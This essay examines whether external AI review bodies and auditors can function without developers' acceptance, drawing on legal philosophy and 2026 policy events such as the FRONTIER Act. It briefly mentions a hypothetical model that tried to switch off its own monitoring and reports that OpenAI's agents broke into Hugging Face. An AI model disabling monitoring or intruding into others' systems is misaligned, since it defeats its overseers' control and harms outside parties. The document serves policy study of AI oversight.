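# Do external AI review bodies need developers' voluntary acceptance to function?

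## External review of AI developers and the meanings of acceptance

External review of AI developers is the examination of an AI company's models or safety practices by an outside organisation, which then reports its findings. It mainly concerns frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some review bodies are private, like METR and Apollo Research, and others are part of governments, like the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of them work under agreements that the companies were free to decline. Legislatures have now passed the first laws that require audits, which raises the new question of whether a review can work when the developer does not accept it.

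Developers already test their own models. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes audits, is quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* as saying of the companies: "They kind of write their own rules." *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to bring in outsiders as well. Companies understand the outside risks of their own systems imperfectly, and release deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Some of the material reviewers need would help attackers or competitors if it were published, so Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators see it confidentially and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

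### Evaluation, audit and inspection

To evaluate a model, researchers usually give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. They may want to know what it can do, such as break into a computer network, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it lies. Developers fix what they can and test again before they decide on a release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make the results informative beyond the settings of the test. Evaluation matters to the question of acceptance because anyone with an ordinary account can evaluate a released model. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had no more access than that at the end of 2025.

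An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three areas: the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and the governance above it (who can stop a release, and whether anyone has done so). A model might refuse every dangerous request in testing while its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a badly guarded server. Testing the model would not reveal this, so an auditor needs things that only the developer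 holds. Gomez and colleagues found in late 2025 that external reviews were still mostly narrow technical evaluations, with little evidence that they covered company-wide governance.

An inspection is a review by an official with the legal power to enter premises, demand documents and seek penalties for refusal. A restaurant, for example, does not negotiate terms with the food inspector. A review is not an inspection merely because a government is involved. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024, but The Next Web points out that a company could legally decline to submit a model and release it anyway, because the centre has no subpoena power or other means of compelling disclosure. An audit by a private firm, meanwhile, can be mandatory, since a statute can require a company to hire one.

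### Contract, reward and legal duty

Most review today depends on a contract that the developer may decline. Since October 2026, for example, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic with access close to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic chose METR, and no law required it to choose any evaluator. Federal policy has so far left developers free to decline review. An executive order that President Trump signed in mid-2026 lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 under the White House accord, a set of voluntary pledges from September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of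 AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A scheme can also reward developers who join. Brundage and colleagues point to a proposed underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company, which would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. A developer could still stay out, but its customers would pay more for insurance and might go elsewhere. Product certification has long worked similarly. Manufacturers pay a laboratory such as Underwriters Laboratories to test their goods when buyers avoid goods without the mark. For frontier AI, this kind of incentive is still mostly a proposal.

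Developers cannot opt out of external review when the law requires it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain government-licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. These would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Illinois, California and the European Union have already passed laws, each with different terms.

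### The four tasks of a review body

To function, a review body has to be appointed, obtain information, publish findings and change what the developer does. It can manage one of these and fail at the next.

Besides signing an agreement, appointing a reviewer involves choosing the reviewer, setting the scope, paying for the work and deciding whether to renew the engagement. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's frontier AI statute, explains that a developer has considerable leverage over the findings when it pays its assessor and controls future engagements. A validly appointed reviewer can therefore be too dependent on its client to use the authority it was given.

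Reviewers can demand some of the information they need more easily than the rest. Gomez and colleagues sort this information into structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, system documentation), operational (staff interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, code, test results) material. An auditor can ask for an organisation chart by name and will know if it doesn't arrive, but the value of an interview depends largely on what the employee thinks to mention.

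Publishing is a separate task because a reviewer may learn a great deal but have no right to disclose it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies have a real interest in confidentiality, but the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence about how dangerous a model is. A developer with a redaction right, the power to remove material before publication, can therefore remove the part that readers most need.

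External review is presumably meant to change what developers do, and some changes are much harder for a developer to accept than others. Rewording a report is easy. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines that METR's updated review anticipated. Repairing a safeguard takes more work, and Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. Postponing a profitable model is harder still, and a company's willingness to reword a document is weak evidence that it would delay a release.

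### Grades of response

Suppose an auditor asks a developer for its log of security incidents. In open refusal, the developer says no or lets the deadline pass, and faces the consequences. In compliance under threat, the developer sends the log after its lawyers weigh the fine against the embarrassment of disclosure, and it would stop sending the log if the fine were abolished. Compliance from habit looks the same from outside, but a compliance officer sends the log because the department sent one last year, without anyone weighing the options.

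Cooperation means giving reviewers more than they asked for. For example, an engineer who is asked only for the March log sends it and adds that the worst incident happened on 2 April. Acceptance means that the people in charge believe they ought to meet the standard the review sets, and would consider a missing log their own failure even if nobody could punish them for it.

Cooperation and acceptance are distinct but easily confused, because they often occur together. A developer may cooperate readily because it wants a government contract, then stop once the contract is secure. Another may sincerely accept review but be difficult to review because its records are disorganized. Accepting review also differs from believing that a particular reviewer is legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. A chief executive could consider outside audits a proper standard for the industry but think that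 a given agency has no right to conduct them.

People within a company can differ over whether they accept outside review. The Decoder reports that employees of leading AI companies have donated to Brundage's institute, while Brundage says their employers set their own terms for outside review. Where managers merely comply and some researchers accept, how an audit goes depends a lot on which of them the auditor meets.

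### What "voluntary acceptance" can mean

The phrase has at least three senses, and the question of whether review bodies need it comes out differently in each.

Acceptance sometimes means consent given beforehand. A review by contract needs this by definition, and a reward scheme needs it too. A review under a legal duty does not, because the duty takes the place of consent. Consent is also not always clearly voluntary. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no one was forcing the company to do anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the decision to political pressure, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Both descriptions are fair, since no statute required the agreements but OpenAI had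 strong reasons not to be seen refusing.

Acceptance can also mean a continuing attitude, which is the strict sense of the word. A company may sign an agreement and later resent the reviewers' visits, or lobby against an audit law and later come to accept it. None of the four tasks logically requires this attitude, since a resentful developer can still hand over a document. Whether reviews get worse without it is an empirical question, and legal philosophers have long had a similar dispute about law in general.

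Acceptance can also mean daily cooperation, such as answering follow-up questions, introducing reviewers to the right engineer and mentioning systems that nobody asked about. A developer's consent to a review does not guarantee this cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal chat. How much a reviewer needs cooperation depends on how much it can find out on its own, which depends on its powers, technical skill and time.

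### A developer that answers every question literally

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. Plainfield, a frontier developer, is legally required to undergo a yearly audit. It pays its auditor on time, hands over every document the auditor asks for by name, answers every question truthfully but as narrowly as the wording allows, and volunteers nothing. Its managers regard the audit as a burden imposed by law.

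The auditor asks whether any model available to customers has tried to switch off its own monitoring. Plainfield truthfully answers no, because the model that did try is an experimental version that only its engineers use. The auditor reports that the customer models show no such behaviour, and readers wrongly conclude that the company has no such problem. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of taking a correct finding about one system to represent the whole company.

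Appointment has clearly succeeded, and publication mostly has, though Plainfield will use every redaction the law allows. Plainfield will also change its conduct to a limited extent. If the report identifies a faulty filter in one product and the law requires a repair, Plainfield will repair that filter but leave the same fault in another product.

Without a developer's acceptance, an auditor mostly loses information. Von Arx values interviews with employees because "they help you find your blind spots", but Plainfield's employees will not help in this way. A statute could partly compensate by obliging developers to disclose every fact material to safety, which would make silence about the experimental model a breach. Since Plainfield obeys rules, it would presumably disclose the model, but it would also interpret "material" as narrowly as it dared. The auditor could instead demand records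 of how the company used its computing hardware. If a large share of the computing went to no model that Plainfield has named, the auditor would know to ask about another model.

The limits of cross-checking are uncertain. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lower two, an auditor may catch mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception. The upper two address deception through much deeper access and continuous monitoring, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Plainfield fits this scale poorly because it neither errs nor lies, yet the auditor still ends up believing something false.

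The dispute over compulsory review is, in effect, about what to do with Plainfield. Some people think a legal mandate is enough if the duty is well written and breaches are punished, whatever managers think of the audit. Others think acceptance is indispensable, because no list of questions can cover what only insiders know to mention. A third group thinks acceptance can be replaced, either by incentives that reward candour or by outsiders who can expose what the company keeps quiet. Which view is right depends on four questions of fact: what reviewers learn when developers consent, what the law can compel when they do not, whether companies comply with audits that the law requires, and whether audits of unwilling companies produce accurate findings and change what those companies do.

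## The view that a legal mandate is enough

Some people would see nothing wrong with Plainfield, the hypothetical developer that obeys every order and volunteers nothing. On their view a review body needs a valid law, officials who apply it and penalties that companies fear. What the developer thinks of the audit matters no more than what a taxpayer thinks of the tax. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

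1. A review body gets its authority from law, not from the consent of the companies it reviews.
2. A legal system exists when its officials accept its basic rules and its subjects by and large obey.
3. Subjects may obey from fear alone.
4. Frontier developers are few, large and easy to identify, so sanctions can reach them.

If all four premises hold, a legislature could set up a review body over the objections of every developer, and the body would have the right to give orders and the means to enforce them. The premises about authority and obedience come from legal philosophers who were thinking about whole populations, so they may not hold for one agency and a handful of companies.

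### The campaign for compulsory audits

Several American politicians called for compulsory audits in 2026. Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about reports that its AI agents had gone rogue. He said the episode showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight", which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create licensed independent verification organisations. The bill would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, according to *What They're Saying*, from Representative Trahan's office.

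The bill's prospects are unclear. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The law firm Crowell & Moring found that both parties support bills with compulsory rules for frontier developers, but expected divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the shape of the coming effort on AI as still unclear. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

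Some advocates want the government to set a minimum safety standard, have an independent auditor check each new model against it before release, and let a regulator block any model that fails. They argue that a company may release a model it recognises as risky because a delay would lose customers to rivals. Such a company could sincerely accept the safety standard and still break it. A rule that binds all competitors removes much of the disadvantage of being careful, which goodwill at a single company cannot do.

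This is a good argument that voluntary review is not enough, but it doesn't show that compulsory review is, since a company might obey an order to wait and still tell the auditor as little as possible. Anyone who thinks compulsory review is enough has to explain how a body can have authority over companies that never agreed to it, and why it can expect them to obey.

### Authority without consent

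The English jurist John Austin thought of law as a kind of command. His main work, *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), describes the subject of jurisprudence as law "set by political superiors to political inferiors". In his analysis of a command, quoted in a Pomona College course handout (2022), one person wishes another to do something or refrain from it, will inflict some evil if the other does not comply, and expresses the wish in words or other signs. Habit makes someone a political superior. The legal philosopher Thomas Adams, in *The Efficacy Condition*, quotes Austin's definition of the sovereign, which does not mention agreement and refers only to the body to which the bulk of a society is "in a habit of obedience or submission".

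An audit statute fits this pattern because Congress wishes a developer to admit an auditor, states the wish in law and attaches a fine. According to the Pomona College handout, Austin held that a duty does not depend on how effective the sanction is, so a developer that can easily afford the fine still has the duty. He also held that a reward cannot be a sanction, so on his account a law that merely offered audited developers cheaper insurance would create no duty to undergo an audit.

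Austin's theory does not require consent, but it also makes it hard to distinguish a regulator from a robber. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen made this objection in *General Theory of Law and State*, first published in 1945. A bandit who demands money expresses a wish and backs it with a threat, yet Kelsen denies that the victim has any duty to pay. Similarly, he argues that an adult's order binds a child if the adult is the child's father or teacher, but not if the adult is a stranger, however strong and stern. Kelsen concludes that a command binds when some further norm authorises the person who gives it.

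For Kelsen, a legal duty rests on a chain of authorisations. Suppose a developer asks why it must open its incident logs to an auditor. The auditor holds a licence from a federal agency, Congress gave the agency the power to issue licences, and the Constitution gave Congress the power to legislate. None of these steps depends on the developer's agreement. The chain has to end somewhere, and Kelsen ends it with the "basic norm", an assumption that people make whenever they treat the constitution as binding. He argues that a norm never becomes binding merely because somebody ordered it or people obeyed it.

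Kelsen explains what one has to assume to call the auditor's demand law, but not why a chief executive who thinks the law foolish should have any moral reason to obey it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked on this second problem. He distinguished legitimate authority, which has a right to obedience, from de facto authority, which claims that right or is believed to have it, and which succeeds in imposing its will on many of those it claims to govern. Raz's "legitimate" is a judgement about the authority itself, whereas sociologists usually mean that its subjects believe in it. An occupying army that sets up a government can have de facto authority over a town even if most people there hate it and never consented to its rule.

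In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate when its subjects would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Frontier developers already have strong reasons not to release a model that would help someone build a biological weapon. If release deadlines distort a company's judgement, as Brundage and his co-authors fear, and an outside auditor would judge better, then the company has reason to defer to the auditor. Consent makes little difference to this reasoning, because the auditor's judgement is equally good or bad whether or not the company agrees to the audit.

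Raz's test can also count against a review body. The Institute for Security and Technology found that some of the main requirements in OpenAI's published legislative blueprint, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If auditors are worse than the company's own engineers at judging a model, Raz's argument gives the company no reason to defer to them about that model, even though the statute is still valid. The premise that authority comes from law is therefore secure as a claim about legal authority, but less secure as an explanation of why anyone should trust the auditor's findings.

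### Obedience from fear

The premises about officials and fear come from *The Concept of Law* (1961) by H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford professor of jurisprudence. Hart named two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. Citizens must generally obey the rules of conduct that are valid by the system's own tests, and officials must accept the rules that settle what counts as law, how to change it and who decides disputes. In Hart's sense, people accept a rule when they use it as a standard for their own conduct and criticise themselves and others for departing from it.

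Hart asks much less of citizens than of officials. Each citizen may obey from any motive and with regard only to his own conduct. Hart concedes that a society in which only the officials accepted the rules would be like a flock of sheep, which might end in the slaughterhouse, but he sees little reason to deny that it has a legal system. Officials are different because not everyone who enforces the law can be doing so out of fear of another enforcer. A developer may pay a fine because it fears the court, but the judges who impose the fine usually do so because they think the statute is the law and that applying it is their job.

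Hart also improved on Austin's account of duty. He says that a bank clerk who hands money to a gunman was obliged to do it, but that nobody would say the clerk had an obligation. Obligations exist where people treat a rule as a common standard, and a person can have an obligation without sharing that attitude. A developer that submits to an audit purely out of fear may feel like the clerk, but it has an obligation because officials accept the audit law as a standard. Kelsen reaches a similar result by treating coercion as part of what a legal rule provides. He considers whether anyone fears the sanction a separate question about the rule's efficacy.

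Hart's theory supports the mandate view for whole legal systems, but it still requires acceptance by officials. In an audit scheme, judges and the regulator's staff clearly count as officials. A licensed private auditor is harder to classify, because deciding whether a developer's risk management is adequate looks like an official's work, but the auditor might be paid by the developer. If the auditor regards the statute only as a source of business, and the developer regards it only as a burden, they can complete every form the law requires without learning anything about the models. Hart was not writing about audit firms, but his reasoning suggests that a mandate needs auditors to accept their duties, even if it can work without developers' acceptance.

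### A review body whose orders nobody follows

Hart and Kelsen set conditions for a whole legal order, not for a single agency. Adams warns against similarly confusing a single rule with the whole legal system, using the example of speeding. Many drivers exceed the speed limit, but it is still the law. If people ignored nearly all the rules for long enough, however, there would eventually be no legal system for the speed limit to belong to.

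Kelsen writes that efficacy is "a condition, not the reason of validity", and the condition applies to the legal order as a whole. The law against theft remains valid even when a thief escapes punishment. By the same reasoning, an audit statute that Congress enacts within its powers is valid from the day it takes effect, because American law on the whole is efficacious. It would be valid even if every frontier developer ignored the auditor. Defenders of the mandate view can therefore easily prove that a review body's orders are law, but not that any developer will follow them.

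Whether a single norm remains valid if nobody ever obeys it is more disputed. Adams mentions that courts in some legal systems treat a rule as invalid after long disuse, a custom called desuetudo or the rule of obsolescence. Hart thought that disuse affected validity only in systems with a rule of this sort, and American courts have seldom recognised one. Kelsen went further in his late work. As Burazin summarises it in *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity*, a norm is valid if it has been laid down and not repealed, and if it is efficacious or at least capable of becoming so. A new audit law meets both conditions before the first audit takes place. If developers then ignored it for decades and no official responded, it would lose its validity on Kelsen's account, although it would probably survive in most American courts.

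A further difficulty is that "efficacy" can be measured in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains Kelsen's term as meaning that the relevant population generally follows the norm. Kelsen himself also counts whether officials carry out the sanction when somebody breaks the norm, and Adams defends this wider measure against Hart, who looked to obedience. Suppose that a developer refuses its audit every year and pays the fine in full. The law is failing if only obedience counts, but working if enforcement counts too, since the courts apply it each time. Either way, the auditor never sees the logs. A mandate can therefore be valid, and even efficacious in Kelsen's sense, while the review it requires never takes place.

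The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha described how Yap, an island group in Micronesia that was under American trusteeship, had a legislature, a few judges and attorneys, and a complete legal code transplanted from the United States, yet few residents knew the laws and most settled disputes in traditional ways. Tamanaha concluded that a legal system can exist without general obedience. Adams replies that the system did control how the government ran and much of life in the capital, so it existed there, though its actual reach was narrower than its official one. He adds that rules that governed only the officials themselves would be more like the rules of a club.

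An audit law could end up in a similar position. An agency might issue licences, write guidance and hold conferences for auditors while developers carried on as before. The review would then not be functioning, even if the statute were valid.

Another of Adams's comparisons better suits opponents of the mandate view. He says that someone who takes the title of referee and judges play by the rules is not enough to give a match a referee unless the players also defer to that person's decisions. A review body is more like the referee of a single match than like a national legal system. But players can defer for poor reasons. A footballer who thinks the referee is incompetent will usually still leave the field when shown a red card, because he expects a longer ban if he stays. Adams's example therefore supports the need for deference but leaves open whether fear can produce it.

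### A few large companies

The best defense of the mandate view is that audits of frontier AI would cover unusually few companies. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026) reports, citing POLITICO, that the FRONTIER Act's audit duty would apply only to companies above high thresholds of annual revenue and spending on computing. These companies have known addresses, bank accounts and lawyers, so they are easier to find than the millions of people a tax authority has to track, some of whom work for cash. A supporter quoted by Representative Obernolte's office praised the bill for tying coverage to large investments in AI research and development, which would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape".

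Each refusal also matters more when a law covers only a few companies. Hart required only that citizens generally obey, which is a sensible standard for a country because a few thousand tax evaders do not bring down its tax system. If an audit law covers five developers and one refuses, the auditors cannot review a fifth of the developers, possibly including the one with the most dangerous model. Such a review body needs close to universal obedience.

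A developer's size also has mixed effects on enforcement. A large developer has a lot to lose and cannot disappear overnight, so a fine can be collected. But it can also pay for lobbying and years of litigation. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* (2026) reports that passing technology regulation in Congress remains very difficult amid heavy lobbying and political contributions from the companies. Austin could assume that the sovereign was superior to those it commanded, but that may not hold when a legislature depends on a company's donations or an army depends on its models.

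How easy it is to identify frontier developers depends on the test. An agency can check spending in a company's accounts, but spending is only a rough guide to danger, since a cheaper model may have the same harmful abilities as an expensive one. OpenAI has asked instead for rules based on what models can do. Such rules would match the law to the risk more closely, but someone would have to evaluate a company's models before knowing whether the law authorized an evaluation. Requiring companies above a spending threshold to report, and then evaluating their models, would avoid most of this circularity.

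The reach of sanctions is also limited by jurisdiction. Kelsen observed that a norm is valid only for a certain territory and for certain persons, as French law is valid only in France. The FRONTIER Act would cover the development and deployment of AI in interstate and foreign commerce, so a foreign developer that sells in the United States probably could not ignore it. A foreign developer that gives its model away and has no American assets would have much less to fear. The premise that sanctions can reach developers holds well for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the kind of companies at which current proposals are mainly aimed.

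### From a valid law to a working review

Even a large, well-known company responds to the penalty it expects, which may be much smaller than the penalty in the statute. Suppose a developer would gain *B* by withholding something from its auditor, the chance of discovery is *p*, and the penalty on discovery is *F*. A company that cares only about money will withhold it whenever *B* is greater than *p* × *F*. Open refusal is impossible to miss, so *p* is close to 1 and a penalty slightly above the gain is enough. But if hiding one alarming test result is worth $50 million and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter this.

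The calculation suggests that a mandate should work well for appointing an auditor, since anyone can see whether a developer has hired one by the deadline, and for obtaining documents that the auditor can name. It should work worse for facts that nobody outside the developer suspects. Advocates of a mandate can try to raise *F*, and some existing laws set penalties well below what such cases would require. But no court can impose a penalty, however large, for an omission that nobody discovers, so advocates also have to raise *p*, for instance with inspections, records of computing use or protection for employees who report their employer.

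A related weakness follows from Austin's own definition of a command, which requires the commander to express a wish. An auditor cannot order a company to produce the records of a model that the auditor has never heard of. A general duty to disclose everything material to safety would help, but the auditor could challenge a company's judgement about what is material only if it learned of that judgement. The legal theorist Lon Fuller and the psychologist Tom Tyler gave more general reasons to doubt that threats can secure this sort of candour.

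Even when a developer complies fully, the auditor may also lack the skill or methods to interpret what it receives. Congress can set a deadline for an audit, but that does not ensure that the necessary science will exist by then. If the auditor does find a serious danger, a law that requires only an audit does not oblige the company to fix it, so advocates of pre-release audits want a regulator with the power to block a model. Without that power, anyone who holds that a mandate is enough has to assume that embarrassment or lawsuits will lead companies to fix what auditors find.

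These additions make the claim more modest and more plausible. A legal mandate may be enough if officials are willing to enforce it, auditors are diligent and know how to examine a model, penalties are large relative to the chance of discovery, and findings have legal consequences. None of these conditions requires the developer to accept the review, but some would be much easier to meet if it did, because auditors would not have to uncover alarming test results that the developer volunteered.

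### OpenAI's request for a mandate

In September 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies that such a law would bind, asked Congress to pass one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and complained that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He also endorsed four California bills, including one that would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks and another that would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

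On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI also supported the provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require third-party audits. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, though it supported only parts of the bill. Diario Libre lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind as supporters of mandatory audits too.

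This looks like acceptance, and it may be. Lehane writes that OpenAI declined to endorse some of the California bills in the past and changed its mind after the recent jump in AI capabilities. But a company could make the same statement for different reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to its existing AI safety law, and cited an expert who thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's intention. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House argue that the leading companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

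The criticism has some force, since a $20 million audit would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a startup. It only partly applies to the FRONTIER Act, because the bill's thresholds would exempt startups, and Lehane asks for requirements only for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". A medium-sized company close to the thresholds might still have reason to worry.

OpenAI may also prefer audits to something stricter. CBS News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers* (2026) reports that in June Altman lobbied against proposals that would require developers to get government approval before releasing new models. An auditor that writes a report is a much smaller obstacle than a regulator that can stop a launch. A federal law might also spare the company from having to follow different rules in every state. OpenAI made its request in the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging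 Face, when staying silent would have hurt the company.

A more sympathetic possibility is that OpenAI thinks outside audits are right but is unwilling to take on the burden while a rival avoids it. Such a company accepts the standard on condition that the law binds everyone. A mandate would make the company's acceptance practical rather than replace it. The competition-based argument for pre-release audits assumes that at least some developers are in this position.

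A developer's stance on the burdensome details would be better evidence than its support for audits in general. It could ask for an auditor that the government chooses, give up its right to redact, or support a duty to disclose dangers that nobody has asked about. A company that wanted only to get good publicity or hamper its competitors would have little reason to do any of these things.

Even sincere support from developers is also a poor test of the mandate view. The view claims that a mandate works on developers that do not want it, so the evidence has to come from unwilling companies. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's audits go well, nobody will be able to tell whether the threat of penalties or the company's own willingness produced the result. A company that supports a law may also be unwilling to be candid under it.

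## The view that review works only when developers accept it

People who think review needs the developer's acceptance worry mainly that an unwilling developer won't be candid. They seldom deny that Congress can require an audit, but they expect it to reveal little if the company's managers resent it. A reviewer has to know what to ask for, and the developer holds most of that knowledge. A law can compel the developer to hand over documents the reviewer can list, but it can't make the developer volunteer what the reviewer doesn't know to request. Penalties deter only the breaches that somebody detects, and detection needs cooperation from inside the company. An unwilling developer can therefore comply with the law and still make the review ineffective.

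Plainfield, the hypothetical developer, does this. If the argument is right, better drafting would do little to change its behavior, because the problem is how its managers see the audit.

### What only the developer knows

OpenAI's early work with METR shows how much a reviewer's knowledge can depend on the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave several early versions of the model to evaluators from the Alignment Research Center, the group that became METR. The evaluators did not get the final version, and they could not fine-tune the earlier ones (train them further on particular tasks). OpenAI disclosed that the final version was better in some areas that had limited the earlier ones, such as problem-solving. METR later wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4, since it lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires. The public knows about these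 gaps because OpenAI described them, and a less open company could have chosen not to.

Reviewers who are given everything can still need an insider to tell them which documents matter. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they admitted that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

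Candour is hard to compel because a legislature can order only what it can describe. In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports that some respondents suggested keeping audits cheap by having auditors ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. Such an audit would miss Plainfield's secrets, because nobody has thought to ask about them.

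The claim that detection needs cooperation is the weakest part of the argument. A company may notice on its own that an AI agent has broken into its network, and records of computing use can reveal a model that the developer never mentioned. Cooperation often makes detection much easier, but detection does not always require it. An unwilling developer can therefore defeat part of the review, but how much depends on what the auditor can find alone.

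### Fuller on what rulers owe the ruled

Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher who debated Hart in 1958, thought Hart's picture of law left out the relationship between those who make rules and those who live under them. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller told the story of King Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. A ruler avoids these failures if the rules are general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey, if they apply only to future conduct, and if officials apply them as announced.

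The list rests on an idea of reciprocity. A government tells people which rules to follow and assures them that it will judge them by those rules. If it breaks that assurance, for instance by punishing people under rules it never published, they have less reason to obey. Fuller extended this idea to matters that the written rules do not cover, writing that a government must also respect "the justified expectations" it creates by how it treats them (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2021).

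Much of what an auditor would like to know falls into this unwritten area. Suppose a developer tells its regulator about a near miss that no rule obliged it to report, and the regulator helps fix the fault. Other developers will expect similar treatment. If the regulator then prosecutes the next company that volunteers a near miss, it may win the case, but developers will probably stop volunteering them. Fuller also warned against laws that require the impossible. If a statute obliged developers to prove that a model is safe by methods that nobody has invented, even a well-meaning company would have to treat the audit as paperwork.

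Hart replied that Fuller's principles were only rules for being effective, and that one could just as well speak of an inner morality of poisoning. This may be a good objection to calling the principles moral, but it does not make them less useful to a review body that wants to be effective.

Still, Fuller's argument only partly supports the acceptance view. His conditions apply to the regulator's behavior, and a regulator can meet all of them while the developer still detests audits. Fuller's reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), discusses fidelity to law as a moral ideal. Plainfield obeys its audit law but is not faithful to it in any sense Fuller would have admired. A fair regulator gives Plainfield a reason to change its attitude but cannot force it to.

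### Tyler on legitimacy and fair procedure

In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (1990) contrasted an instrumental explanation of obedience, in which people respond to rewards and penalties, with a normative one, in which they respond to their sense of what is right. He concluded that people comply more because they believe legal authorities are legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment. He therefore argued that lawmakers would do better to make the legal system worthy of respect than to frighten people.

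Fairness here mostly means fair procedure. People are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if the authority heard their side, treated them politely and applied the same rules to everyone. An auditor could let a developer's engineers respond to a finding before publication, and test rival companies' models in the same way. However, showing a company a finding early also gives it time to argue for milder wording.

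Tyler's work is especially relevant to audits because he came to treat cooperation as separate from obedience. In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, Sunshine and Tyler examined whether the legitimacy of the police affected people's compliance with the law, their cooperation with officers, and their support for giving the police more power. Someone who never breaks the law may still refuse to tell a detective what he saw, much as Plainfield sends its logs on time but volunteers nothing. Tyler considered deterrence an expensive and not very effective way to get even compliance, and recommended that authorities aim for willing acceptance and cooperation instead.

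Under Tyler's theory, however, people may obey a rule they dislike. A driver may think a speed limit absurd but keep to it because the council is entitled to set it. A developer might consider outside audits a waste of time but be open with an agency whose authority it respects. If Tyler is right, a review body needs developers to regard it as legitimate, but doesn't need them to accept outside review as a proper standard.

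It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to companies. Sunshine and Tyler studied the public's relations with the police, where a person who feels respected can decide alone to be more helpful. A company's compliance officer may not have that freedom, because a chief executive who wants to release a model by a certain date can overrule them.

### The enforcement pyramid

The regulatory theory that best fits the acceptance view comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted to end a dispute between people who thought companies obey only when threatened and people who thought persuasion works. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes their model as arguably the most influential account of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

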